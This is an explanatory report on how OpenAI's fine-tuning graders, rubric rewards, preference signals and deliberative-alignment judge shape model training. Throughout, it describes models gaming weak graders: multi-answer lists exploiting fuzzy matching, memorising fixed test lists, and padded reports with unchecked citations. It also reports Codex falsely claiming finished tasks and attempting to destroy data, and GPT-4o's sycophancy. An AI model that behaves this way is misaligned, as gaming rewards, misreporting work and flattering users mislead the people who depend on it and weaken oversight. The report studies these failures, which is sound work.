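If a grader checks only whether an answer contains the reference, a model can answer "yes or no" and earn full marks when the reference is "yes". Requiring an exact match prevents this but still allows guessing. In the guide's main example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review". If 70% of the correct answers in such a dataset were "yes", a model could earn an average score of 0.7 by always answering "yes". OpenAI therefore advises customers to balance their labels or give rare cases more weight. It also recommends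 making tasks "guess-proof", for instance by dividing broad categories into narrower ones or replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

Exact matching can also penalize correct answers. For tool calls, OpenAI's *Graders* proposes one string check on the tool's name and another on its arguments, each worth half the reward. It warns that the arguments check would give no credit if the model wrote 1 instead of 1.0 or abbreviated a state's name.

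### Text similarity

A text similarity grader scores how closely an answer resembles a reference, from 0 to 1. Customers can choose fuzzy matching, which tolerates small spelling differences, or measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases. OpenAI recommends these graders for longer answers where an expert has written a reference. OpenAI does not allow cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning, as a reward in fine-tuning.

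The available measures therefore reward similar wording, which is an unreliable guide to whether an answer is right. In OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a tutorial, o4-mini answered 100 medical questions before any fine-tuning. The scoring formula was 0.85 times a fuzzy match plus 0.15 times an exact match. Some of the results were:

| o4-mini's answer | Reference answer | Score |
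|---|---|---|
| enveloped double stranded linear dna virus | double-stranded, enveloped dna virus | 0.85 |
| gallstone ileus | gall stone ileus | 0.82 |
| hypopituitarism | pituitary adenoma | 0.48 |
| amygdala | hippocampus | 0.18 |

"Gallstone ileus" is correct but loses 0.18 points because of a space. Hypopituitarism, a hormone deficiency, is a different condition from pituitary adenoma, a tumour, but the wrong answer gets almost half marks because the two names share many letters.

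The answer about the virus shows how a model could game this formula. That answer earned the full 0.85 for the fuzzy match despite the extra word "linear", because this version of fuzzy matching ignores extra words when every word of the reference is present. A model could therefore list several diagnoses and earn at least 0.85 whenever the list included the right one. In the prompt, OpenAI asks for exactly one phrase, but the fuzzy match doesn't enforce that.

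### Score models

For answers that code can't grade, a customer can prompt a second model to act as the reward model. The customer writes the criteria and inserts the answer and any reference material. The grader model returns a number and short notes on its reasoning. The service limits the number to a range the customer sets and uses the result as the reward, treating anything that is not a number as 0. OpenAI listed nine of its own models for this role, from GPT-4.1 nano to o3. OpenAI gives −1 as an example of a score that a prompt might request, so a customer can penalize answers as well as withhold reward.

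In the security-policy example, OpenAI has GPT-4o grade explanations on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. The prompt includes the whole policy, and sample answers with their scores. One sample question is whether the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy does not mention. The sample scores are:

- 1 for saying that the company encrypts stored data but that someone needs to check about data in transit;
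- 0.5 for claiming that the company encrypts both;
- 0.25 for the vague statement that "all data is protected with encryption";
- 0 for claiming that the company does not encrypt data in transit.

These scores favour confident, reassuring answers. Nothing in the policy shows whether the company encrypts data in transit, but an answer claiming that it does scores 0.5 and one denying it scores 0. The same prompt instructs the grader to give 0 to an answer that "hallucinates policy details", so the examples conflict with the written criteria. A model in training could learn to exploit the difference.

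OpenAI advises customers to test a grader before training against it. They should collect answers of varying quality, have experts rank them, and check that the grader ranks them in the same order. When they find an answer that the grader misjudges, they should revise the grader's prompt and add the answer to the test. OpenAI also recommends including examples of great, fair and poor answers in the prompt.

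Testing can't cover everything a model may try during training. OpenAI warns that models sometimes learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses, and suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts. A model that has hacked its grader will get high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts. The service's own measurements can't replace this comparison, because they use the same grader. During a job, the service keeps the three versions of the model with the highest average reward on validation data, so a flaw in the grader can affect which versions it keeps.

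### Python graders

A Python grader, the most flexible type, is a program that receives the model's output and the row of data and returns a number. A customer could use it to check whether two equations are equivalent, award points by an item's position in a list, or run code against tests. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* lists three common uses, the first of which is turning instructions into code or configurations that must pass fixed tests.

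The program can run for up to two minutes with two processor cores and two gigabytes of memory. It has no network access, so it can't consult a language model. If it crashes or returns something other than a number, the reward is 0. A bug in the grader can therefore look like a failure by the model, and a correct answer may get no reward if it takes too long to check.

Python graders can only enforce the checks that the customer wrote into them. If a customer tests a sorting function on three lists, a model can earn full marks by recognising those lists and returning the expected results.

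### Multigraders

A multigrader combines the scores of several graders through a formula. The formula can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, along with functions such as minimum, maximum and square root. A multigrader can include a label model grader, in which a model labels the answer and the customer decides which labels count as a pass, but it can't include another multigrader.

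The formula determines how easily a model can make up for a failure on one criterion. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model extracts a name and an email address. A string check grades the email, fuzzy matching grades the name, and the reward is their average. The reward is therefore at most 0.5 if the email is wrong and at least 0.5 if it is right.

Averaging also lets a model earn half marks for the email alone. A customer who considers an answer useless unless both parts are right could multiply the scores or take the smaller one, so that getting only one part right earns nothing. But if the model rarely gets both right, almost every attempt scores near zero and the model has little to learn from.

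Even when a formula multiplies scores, the reward depends on the quality of the graders. About a month after the service opened, an outside researcher used it to teach o4-mini to write jokes about given topics. The reward multiplied a model's scores for relevance and humour, with a penalty for jokes over 270 characters. The resulting jokes crammed in references to their topics. In one about the moral status of AI, a laptop convened a "Kantian tribunal" and indicted a toaster. The researcher thought the relevance grader was rewarding these lists of references and did not find the jokes very funny. This is one anecdote from an unfinished run in which the reward had risen only slightly, so it doesn't show how often graders fail in this way.

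### How partial credit changes what a model learns

OpenAI advises customers to produce "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because gradual scores help show during training which changes matter. For example, suppose the correct label for the encryption question is "needs review", and the reward is 0.7 times an exact match on the label plus 0.3 times a model's score for the explanation. The explanations below are OpenAI's sample answers, with its scores, but the labels and weights are invented for illustration.

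| Label | Explanation | Exact match | Model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs review | All data is protected with encryption | 1 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| yes | The company encrypts data in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Needs review | The company encrypts stored data; someone must check data in transit | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The last attempt is the best of the three, but it fails the exact match because of its capital N. The average reward is about 0.41. The vague attempt is 0.37 above the average, so training makes it more likely, and the best attempt is 0.11 below it, so training makes it less likely.

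If both weights were 0.5, as in OpenAI's own formula for this task, the rewards would be 0.625, 0.25 and 0.5, with an average of about 0.46. The best attempt would be 0.04 above the average, so training would slightly reinforce it. Only the weights differ between the two cases, so the choice of weights determines whether the best attempt becomes more or less likely. Accepting either capitalisation would fix the problem more directly.

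When every attempt fails the exact match, partial credit can still reinforce one of them. If the exact match were the only reward, all the attempts would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. Suppose all three attempts have the wrong label. The first explanation claims encryption in transit, the second makes the vague statement, and the third denies encryption in transit. With the 0.7 and 0.3 weights, they earn 0.15, 0.075 and 0. The first attempt scores above the average of 0.075, so training reinforces it, even though its label is wrong and its claim about encryption is unsupported.

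### What the interface returns

According to *Alpha*, OpenAI's technical reference for the service, a customer who runs a grader on one answer receives a single number called "reward" and a set of "sub-rewards". Training needs one number for each attempt, so a multigrader has to combine the scores from its parts, even when they conflict, before the model learns from the result. Customers can also follow the average score from each part during a job, which OpenAI recommends as a way to notice when a model is overfitting to one grader.

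The reference also lists errors that can occur during grading, and OpenAI's guide explains several of them. For example, a sample parse error often means that the model produced invalid JSON, and a runtime error means that the customer's Python code failed. Other errors are listed without a definition. A "model grader refusal error" presumably means that the grader model declined to score an answer, perhaps because of its subject. An "unresponsive reward error" might mean that a grader returned nothing in time.

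A "truncated observation error" is harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, an observation is what a model receives from its environment, such as the output of a tool. The name could come from a system that OpenAI built for longer tasks with tools, or it could mean that the service cut off a long input. The name alone is not enough evidence to draw a conclusion about OpenAI's internal training.

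The guide includes a log that OpenAI says comes from a real training job. At one step, the job's only grader gave an average reward of about 0.447, but the average for the whole step was about 0.422. The token counts and averages in the log are consistent with 510 attempts, of which the grader scored 501. Those 501 attempts would have earned 224 points, while all 510 would have earned 215. The other nine would therefore have contributed −9 points, or −1 each if they all received the same reward.

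OpenAI's guide doesn't mention such a penalty, and the log doesn't show why the grader skipped those attempts. The model may have failed to finish them. If this reading is right, the service penalized an ungraded attempt more than a wrong answer, which would normally earn 0. This is an inference from one customer job, but it shows that the training reward can include something the customer's grader did not assign.

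### What the service implies about OpenAI's own training

OpenAI made its strongest statement about the connection in the 2024 livestream, when a presenter called reinforcement fine-tuning "the same technique that we use internally at OpenAI to train our frontier models" and gave GPT-4o and the o1 series as examples. Mark Chen said in his introduction that the service uses the reinforcement learning algorithms that took OpenAI's models from an advanced high-school level to an expert PhD level.

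These claims are explicit and name o1, but the word "technique" has to be broad enough to include GPT-4o, which had none of o1's reasoning training. It may mean little more than sampling answers, scoring them and reinforcing the better ones, which would describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as training on mathematics with known answers.

The presenters also said that the customer brings the dataset and the grader, while OpenAI provides the algorithms and the computing systems that run them. The statement about a shared technique therefore applies only to what OpenAI supplies, and not to the customer's grader.

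One presenter said that the service grades the model's final answer, then reinforces lines of thinking that led to correct answers and discourages those that led to incorrect ones. Together with the guide's reference to policy-gradient updates, this implies that o1's training used a policy-gradient algorithm and could reinforce a chain of thought based on the answer it produced. These statements don't identify the algorithm, since Proximal Policy Optimization and DeepSeek's method are both policy-gradient methods. They also don't show that OpenAI graded only the final answer in o1's training.

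The service also shows which kinds of reward OpenAI's training system can use. By 2025, OpenAI could train o4-mini on exact matches, text similarity, the results of custom programs, scores from another model, or a weighted mixture of these. OpenAI's researchers probably had every option that the company sold to customers, but they may not have used them all for o1 in 2024. In the December livestream, the presenters said they might add Python graders later.

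The internal system must also have had capabilities that the service lacked. OpenAI's tool training for o3 and o4-mini, for example, would normally require the model to call a tool, read the result and continue. The researcher who trained o4-mini to write jokes found that the service supported only a single response to each prompt, without interaction with people or an environment. The service also could not use human graders or a fine-tuned model as a grader. If OpenAI used rewards of those kinds for o3, the service's documentation would not show it.

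The specific numbers in the documentation are even weaker evidence. OpenAI chose weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for a fictional company's security policy, and 0.85 and 0.15 for a medical tutorial. It had no reason to copy either pair from its own models' training. The libraries available to Python graders are also weak evidence. They cover symbolic mathematics, chemistry, biology and database queries, which suggests what OpenAI expected customers to work on. Researchers training o1 might have wanted the same libraries, but so would many customers.

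Press coverage repeated the claim about a shared technique without adding evidence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just got a major upgrade with world-changing potential* said the service opened up methods previously reserved for GPT-4o and the o1 series, a description close to the one in the livestream.

OpenAI's advice to customers may reveal more about its internal experience than the examples do. OpenAI warns that models exploit weak graders, guess when guessing is rewarded and learn little from tasks they always fail. These warnings would apply to any large training run, including its own. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it learned these lessons from training o1, from customers' jobs or from published research.

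## Rewards for open-ended work: rubrics, model graders and human preferences

A research report or a change to a large program has no single correct version, so a grader can't score it by comparing it with a reference answer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers use a second model to score such work. In February 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had used a similar method to train one of its own models, which it built on an early version of o3. OpenAI's statements about rewards for matching human preferences are less specific.

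### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. It replaces the hard question of how good a report is with smaller questions that a person or a model can answer more consistently. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI search company Perplexity, used rubrics in DRACO, a benchmark of research tasks based on real user requests. Each task's rubric covers factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, and other qualities. DRACO tests finished systems, but a developer could use the same kind of score as a reward.

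Suppose a town asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and a model writes three reports. The rubric and scores below are invented.

| Criterion | Points available | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the costs of both kinds of bus over ten years | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cites sources that support every cost figure | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Considers how far electric buses can travel in winter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
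| Points out which estimates are uncertain | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Dividing each total by 10 gives rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.6. Training would make report B more likely and report A less likely.

Report A lost three points because one of its citations doesn't support the figure next to it. If the grader didn't open the source, it might award those points anyway. Report A would then earn 0.8, the average would rise to 0.7, and training would reinforce the report with the false citation. Over many tasks, the model could learn that citations only need to look right. The rubric also has no effect on anything it leaves out, such as length, so a report could be padded to forty pages without losing a point.

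OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 give some idea of how reliable a model grader can be. OpenAI had a model with web access look for factual errors in GPT-5's answers, and asked people to check the same claims independently. It reports that the people and the grader agreed 75% of the time, and that when they disagreed, the grader tended to be better at finding errors. In training, grader mistakes that were consistently biased would do more harm than the same number of random ones.

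### The deep research model

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) contains the most direct public statement about how a model built on o3 was graded. The model powers deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a report with citations. Its training tasks ranged from objective ones with known answers to "more open-ended tasks with accompanying rubrics for grading". During training, a "chain-of-thought model", which reasons before it answers, graded the responses against the known answers or the rubrics.

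These grades were almost certainly the reward, or part of it. OpenAI doesn't call them rewards, but it says in the same passage that the model learned to browse, use Python and write reports through reinforcement learning on these tasks.

OpenAI used a model to grade even tasks with known answers. This makes sense for web research, where one report might give a date as "12 March 1987" and another as "the second Thursday of that month". But it means a verifiable reward can still depend on a model's judgement. The known answer can also be wrong. When OpenAI tested deep research on PersonQA, its set of questions about people, the model sometimes lost marks for listing more of a celebrity's children than the outdated answer key did. Training tasks about current facts could also go out of date.

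OpenAI did not name the grader model or say who wrote the rubrics, how it weighted the criteria or what share of the tasks had rubrics. It also didn't say whether the grader could open the cited web pages, which would determine whether the grader could catch the false citation in report A.

The disclosure covers a version of o3 that OpenAI optimized for browsing and trained on new datasets, not the o3 it released two months later. The later model also learned to use tools through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had a working rubric grader by then, so it is reasonable to infer that OpenAI used rubric rewards for it too. But OpenAI doesn't mention rubrics in its training summary for o3. It did say that it trained deep research on safety datasets reused from o1's training, but it didn't say that it reused the research rubrics for o3.

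In the deep research system card, OpenAI wrote more vaguely that, "as with other models", post-training may reward factuality and may reward refusals that reduce bias. This doesn't establish whether OpenAI used either reward for any particular model. One test result suggests that any reward for caution was weak. On ambiguous questions where the right answer was "unknown", deep research was right 63% of the time, compared with 96% for o1 (OpenAI, 2024).

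Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a summary of an interview with the developers, says they trained the model on carefully chosen examples of complex browsing tasks. It describes deep research as suited to work that rigid rules can't capture, which is where rubrics would be most useful.

### Press reports of a "universal verifier"

Shortly before GPT-5's launch in August 2025, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* that OpenAI was increasingly relying on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates responses, even for subjective tasks such as creative writing. It added that OpenAI had used the verifier in its 2025 mathematical olympiad model. The article draws on The Information's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, whose sources include unnamed people who worked on OpenAI's models.

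OpenAI's researchers do not use the term in the interviews described here, but some of their remarks are consistent with the reports. Alexander Wei, who worked on the olympiad model, told Scientific American that the team wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. He noted that people find it easier to agree on whether a proof is correct than on the quality of a poem. *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* quotes his colleague Noam Brown calling the progress on hard-to-verify tasks "a departure from our previous focus on verifiable rewards".

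If the quotation is accurate, Brown came closer than his colleagues to saying that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models learned mainly from checkable answers. The word "focus" allows exceptions, and deep research was one. *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* treats the universal verifier as speculation and points out that a language model used as a verifier would make mistakes, just as the model it grades does.

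The verifier's connection to GPT-5 is doubtful. The Decoder describes OpenAI's growing reliance on the verifier in general terms and doesn't explicitly say that GPT-5 learned from it. Sheryl Hsu also said that the olympiad work was not in GPT-5, so if the verifier was the olympiad model's grader, GPT-5 may have launched without it or with an earlier version.

The reports may also have given a new name to something OpenAI was already doing. By February 2025, it had a reasoning model grading research reports against rubrics, and a "universal" verifier could be the same idea applied to more subjects, though this is a guess. OpenAI itself has not made the claim about a universal verifier, so the claim is inferred at best, even if the unnamed sources were in a position to know.

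### codex-1 and the preferences of programmers

Tests can show that code works, but not whether a colleague would want to maintain it. In May 2025, OpenAI released codex-1, a version of o3 that powers its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the company trained codex-1 with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to follow instructions precisely, run tests repeatedly until they passed, and write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that other programmers review before it becomes part of a project.

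OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) calls alignment with human coding preferences "a primary goal" of training codex-1, and says that the model consistently produced cleaner changes than o3. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, which summarises an interview with the developers, lists some of these preferences: proper descriptions of changes, a matching code style, comprehensive tests, and code that is ready to merge.

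Suppose two of codex-1's attempts both pass every test, but one changes 12 lines and the other rewrites 300. A reward based only on tests would give both the same score. If style could add up to 0.2 to the 1 given for passing the tests, the short change might score 1.15 and the long one 1.02, so the model would learn to make shorter changes. A change that failed the tests would score at most 0.2, however good its style.

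OpenAI has not said whether or how it turned programmers' preferences into a score. It could have trained a reward model on programmers' choices between pairs of code changes, written a rubric for a grader model, or compared each attempt with the change a project's maintainers had accepted. It could also have taught style through example solutions. The addendum says that codex-1's "additional training data" emphasized human-like coding style, which would fit any of these methods. Codex-1 improved on o3 in this respect, so o3 probably had weaker training on coding preferences, or none.

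In the standing instructions it published for codex-1, OpenAI tells the model to save its work with the version-control program Git and adds that "only committed code will be evaluated". The wording would fit a training or testing system in which a grader reads the saved files, but it could also just be an effective way to get the model to save its work.

OpenAI was much more explicit about rewards for honesty. In early tests, it found that Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as modifying code that didn't exist. OpenAI therefore altered real coding environments and generated artificial ones so that, for example, a key file was missing. During reinforcement learning, it penalized the model for results inconsistent with its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limits of the environment and uncertainty. These rewards for a model in the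 o3 family are among the clearest that OpenAI has disclosed.

To apply the penalty, the grader presumably needed a record of the model's actions as well as the finished code. OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader was a program, a model or a person. On artificial tasks with unexpected problems, the agent correctly said it couldn't finish in 85% of cases, up from 15%. The test tasks resembled the training tasks, so the improvement may have been smaller in ordinary use.

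OpenAI later used similar rewards for gpt-5-thinking. It gave the model tasks with broken tools, questions about missing images and coding tasks with insurmountable obstacles, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do what was asked. OpenAI classified 9% of gpt-5-thinking's responses about missing images as deceptive, compared with 87% for o3. In the coding test, the figures were 17% for gpt-5-thinking and 47% for o3. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

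The training aims for codex-1 carried over to at least one successor, GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes that model's training in almost the same words and says it was like codex-1's. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt to destroy data when they came across a user's edits, so for GPT-5.3-Codex it added a second model that acted as a user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked.

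### Evidence of preference rewards in o1 and o3

OpenAI's o1 system card contains the best evidence that people's preferences affected o1's reward. OpenAI wrote that models' deception of users could plausibly result from "reward hacking during the RLHF alignment step", and that, for example, optimizing for user satisfaction could lead to overly agreeable or inaccurate answers. The word "the" suggests that training included a step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

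The passage introduces a test of o1 models, which implies that o1 went through RLHF and so had a preference reward. But OpenAI refers to "our models" and is describing a risk, so it may have meant its models in general. In the test, OpenAI had GPT-4o look for deception in about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of them, and OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview tried to deceive a user for any reason other than satisfying the request. This would fit a reward for pleasing users, but also most other ways of training a model to be helpful.

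OpenAI also wrote in the launch post for o1-preview that it could not train user preferences onto the chain of thought, which suggests that it trained them onto something else, presumably the final answer.

OpenAI also reported that "incremental post-training improvements" made the December 2024 release of o1 better at following formats and instructions than a near-final version. Developers often use preference rewards to improve these qualities, but they can also use a program to check, for example, that an answer has exactly three paragraphs, or train the model on example responses. In the same card, OpenAI says it "supervised" o1 to put system instructions above those of developers and users, which suggests that it taught at least some instruction-following by example.

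In a late-2025 interview with Latent Space, Josh McGrath, an OpenAI researcher who worked on post-training for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, described RLHF and training on verifiable rewards as policy-gradient methods that share the same mathematics but use different input data. He considers verifiable answers the more trustworthy signal. If the mathematics is the same, OpenAI could easily have combined the two kinds of reward in one training run, but this doesn't show that it did so for o1 or o3.

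OpenAI has published less evidence about o3. The company said that the model's data included information from users and human trainers, but not whether any of it served as a preference signal. The Information cited two people involved in o3's development who said that most of the gains OpenAI had published in December 2024 disappeared when researchers turned the model into a chat version. The Decoder reported one source's explanation that the model had too little training for real conversation. If these accounts are right, OpenAI adapted o3 for chat in a separate stage, which would be a likely place for preference rewards, but neither account specifies what OpenAI rewarded in that stage.

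### Combined rewards and sycophancy in GPT-4o

OpenAI's most detailed description of a mixture of rewards is about GPT-4o, which is not an o-series model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

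OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. OpenAI first trains a model on ideal responses from people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

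OpenAI has not published the weights or explained what the primary signal measured, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose someone shares a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user-rating signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
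| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The primary signal still prefers candour in the last row, but it no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't catch the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence of quality, because the new reward had trained the model to win approval. OpenAI had already said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

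This account is only weak evidence about the o-series. OpenAI said it described how the company updates "models in ChatGPT", and o3 and o4-mini had joined ChatGPT nine days before the update was complete. However, the account discusses only updates to GPT-4o. It shows that OpenAI could combine many reward signals by early 2025, but not that user ratings contributed to o3's reward.

For GPT-5, OpenAI did say that it scored responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score "as a reward signal in training". In a later test where lower scores are better, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't report a score for o3, so the test doesn't show whether o3 was also sycophantic.

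### A reward for a "Nerdy" personality

*Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) is OpenAI's clearest statement about a reward for style. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

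To find the cause, OpenAI compared responses from its reinforcement learning runs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other responses to the same tasks. A reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to responses that mentioned these creatures. OpenAI doesn't say whether the signal came from a prompted model or from one trained on human preferences.

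OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but goblins also became more common in responses without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. According to OpenAI, some rewarded responses contained goblins, and the model carried the habit over to other prompts. OpenAI says it then reinforced the habit by using model-written responses as examples for further training.

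OpenAI has said that it used a separate reward for style in these later models. The company also wrote that "many small incentives" shape a model's behaviour, which suggests that the Nerdy signal was one of several. OpenAI did not say in the post whether o1 or o3 had a comparable reward.

The spread of the habit also makes it harder to infer a model's rewards from its behaviour. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example responses it had used to train GPT-5.5, so the model may have picked up at least part of the habit by imitation.

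## The judge model that reads the safety specification

OpenAI has documented its rewards for safe answers more fully than any other part of the o-series reward. In December 2024, it published a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. The method relies on a judge model, a reasoning model that is given the relevant rules in its prompt and scores responses. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) states that OpenAI used the judge's scores as a reward when it trained o1 and o3-mini.

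OpenAI wanted to fix two weaknesses in earlier safety training. Models had to answer at once, without thinking through borderline cases, and they had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback and in Constitutional AI, a related method from Anthropic, developers use written rules to label or rank responses. According to *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI's post announcing its own method, the model in training learns from the labels and never sees the rules.

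### From written rules to training examples

OpenAI's safety specification consists of content policies and style guidelines. Each content policy covers one category of risk, such as violence, self-harm, illicit behaviour, or regulated advice on medical and legal matters. It sets out which requests the model should fulfil, which it should refuse, and which need a "safe completion", a careful response that neither simply complies nor simply refuses. The style guidelines cover the wording of responses. For example, a hard refusal should contain only an apology of at most one sentence and a brief statement that the model can't help. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts should instead get a supportive answer, because a flat refusal could do harm.

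The detailed policy for one category is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) long. All the policies together would not fit in the model's prompt, so OpenAI prepares a version of the specification for each category, with that category's policy in full and summaries of the others. Guan and colleagues found that models also focused more on the relevant rules in this format.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make a convincing copy of a disabled person's parking permit. If this were a training prompt, it would go through these steps:

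1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It labels the prompt as illicit behaviour and adds the specification for that category. It also adds instructions to cite the relevant rules and to decide whether to comply, refuse or give a safe completion.
3. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer. It might reason that the user wants to forge an official document, cite the rule against instructions that facilitate wrongdoing, and refuse.
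4. OpenAI discards malformed responses. The judge model scores the others, and OpenAI keeps those with high scores.
5. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompt, which leaves the user's question, the chain of thought and the answer.
6. OpenAI trains the helpful-only model to reproduce the chain of thought and the answer, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning cites rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model has to learn to recall them.
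7. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more safety-related prompts, and the judge's scores provide a reward.

Guan and colleagues describe this as a combination of process-based and outcome-based supervision. The process-based part comes in step 6, when the model learns to imitate whole chains of thought. This is not a process reward, because no grader scores individual reasoning steps. During reinforcement learning, the judge does not receive the chain of thought.

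The procedure doesn't require people to write or rate responses. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because, as models improve, fewer people are qualified to assess their work. People still write the specification and supply some of the labels that the judge sees.

### How the judge scores a response

The judge has no special training on OpenAI's rules and receives them only in its prompt. OpenAI can therefore change what the judge rewards by editing the specification, whereas a reward model trained on human preferences may need new preference data whenever a policy changes.

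In the filtering step, the judge's prompt contains the conversation, the chain of thought, the answer and the specification for the category. The judge must rate the answer for correctness, helpfulness and compliance with the policies, and consider the quality of the reasoning. The helpfulness criterion matters because a model could avoid giving dangerous instructions by refusing every request. Guan and colleagues don't specify the scale or explain how the judge combines the criteria into one score.

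Many prompts come with extra information, such as a label for the ideal type of response. The labels come from both people and models, and some are wrong. OpenAI adds them to the judge's prompt with the words "consider that another AI determined", even when a person supplied the label, and asks the judge to agree or disagree and explain why.

Suppose a user asks the model to translate a sentence that requests bomb-making instructions, and the label recommends a refusal. OpenAI's rules allow the model to translate text the user provides, even text it isn't allowed to write itself. A judge that treated the label as fact would reward a refusal. Treating the label as an opinion lets the judge check it against the specification and reject it. Guan and colleagues report that this approach guides the judge without making it rely too heavily on noisy labels.

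The judge can also make mistakes. In the filtering step, OpenAI has it score each response k times and keeps the lowest score, because the judge may miss a problem in any single run. Guan and colleagues don't give the value of k, so the example below assumes three runs, with invented scores from 0 to 1 and a cut-off of 0.6.

| Response | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
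| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Response A politely refuses to help forge the permit but mentions which paper looks most authentic. Only the judge's third run detects this. Response B refuses a little clumsily, without giving any such help. If OpenAI used the average score across runs, both responses would pass and A would rank higher. With the minimum score, only B passes.

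Taking the minimum score across several runs makes the judge less likely to miss a flaw. If each run had an independent 50% chance of catching a flaw, three runs would all miss it 12.5% of the time. Extra runs can't correct a judge that misreads a rule the same way every time, though. The minimum also makes false alarms more common. If each run independently gave a low score to 10% of good responses, three runs would reject about 27% of them. This matters little in filtering, because the model can generate more responses, but in reinforcement learning it would discourage good answers. Guan and colleagues describe the minimum only for filtering, so OpenAI may have scored responses differently when it used the judge for reward.

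### Which models learned from the judge's scores

Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI used the supervised stage for all o-series models but added "this particular reward signal", the reward from the judge, for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI also describes o1-preview as a product of deliberative alignment, but that model learned from the supervised examples and not from this reward.

Guan and colleagues call the judge's score an "additional" reward signal, so it was not o1's only reward. They don't say how much weight it had, or whether the reward for a safety-related prompt included anything else, such as a score from a human-preference model.

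In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says deliberative alignment enables the models to reason about its safety policies, but doesn't mention a judge. The method's name alone doesn't show that the judge supplied reward for these models, since OpenAI also used the name for o1-preview.

A later paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence about o3. It states that OpenAI used deliberative alignment for o1 and o3. It divides the method into a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage, and contrasts its own reward with one that depends on whether the model "correctly refused". This implies that o3 earned reward for refusing or complying correctly. The paper doesn't show that o3's judge was the same model as o1's or had the same prompt.

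The evidence for o4-mini is weaker. Yuan and colleagues trained a comparison model with "refusal-oriented objectives" in a setup they describe as similar to o4-mini's. The released o4-mini probably had a similar reward, but they were describing a research model.

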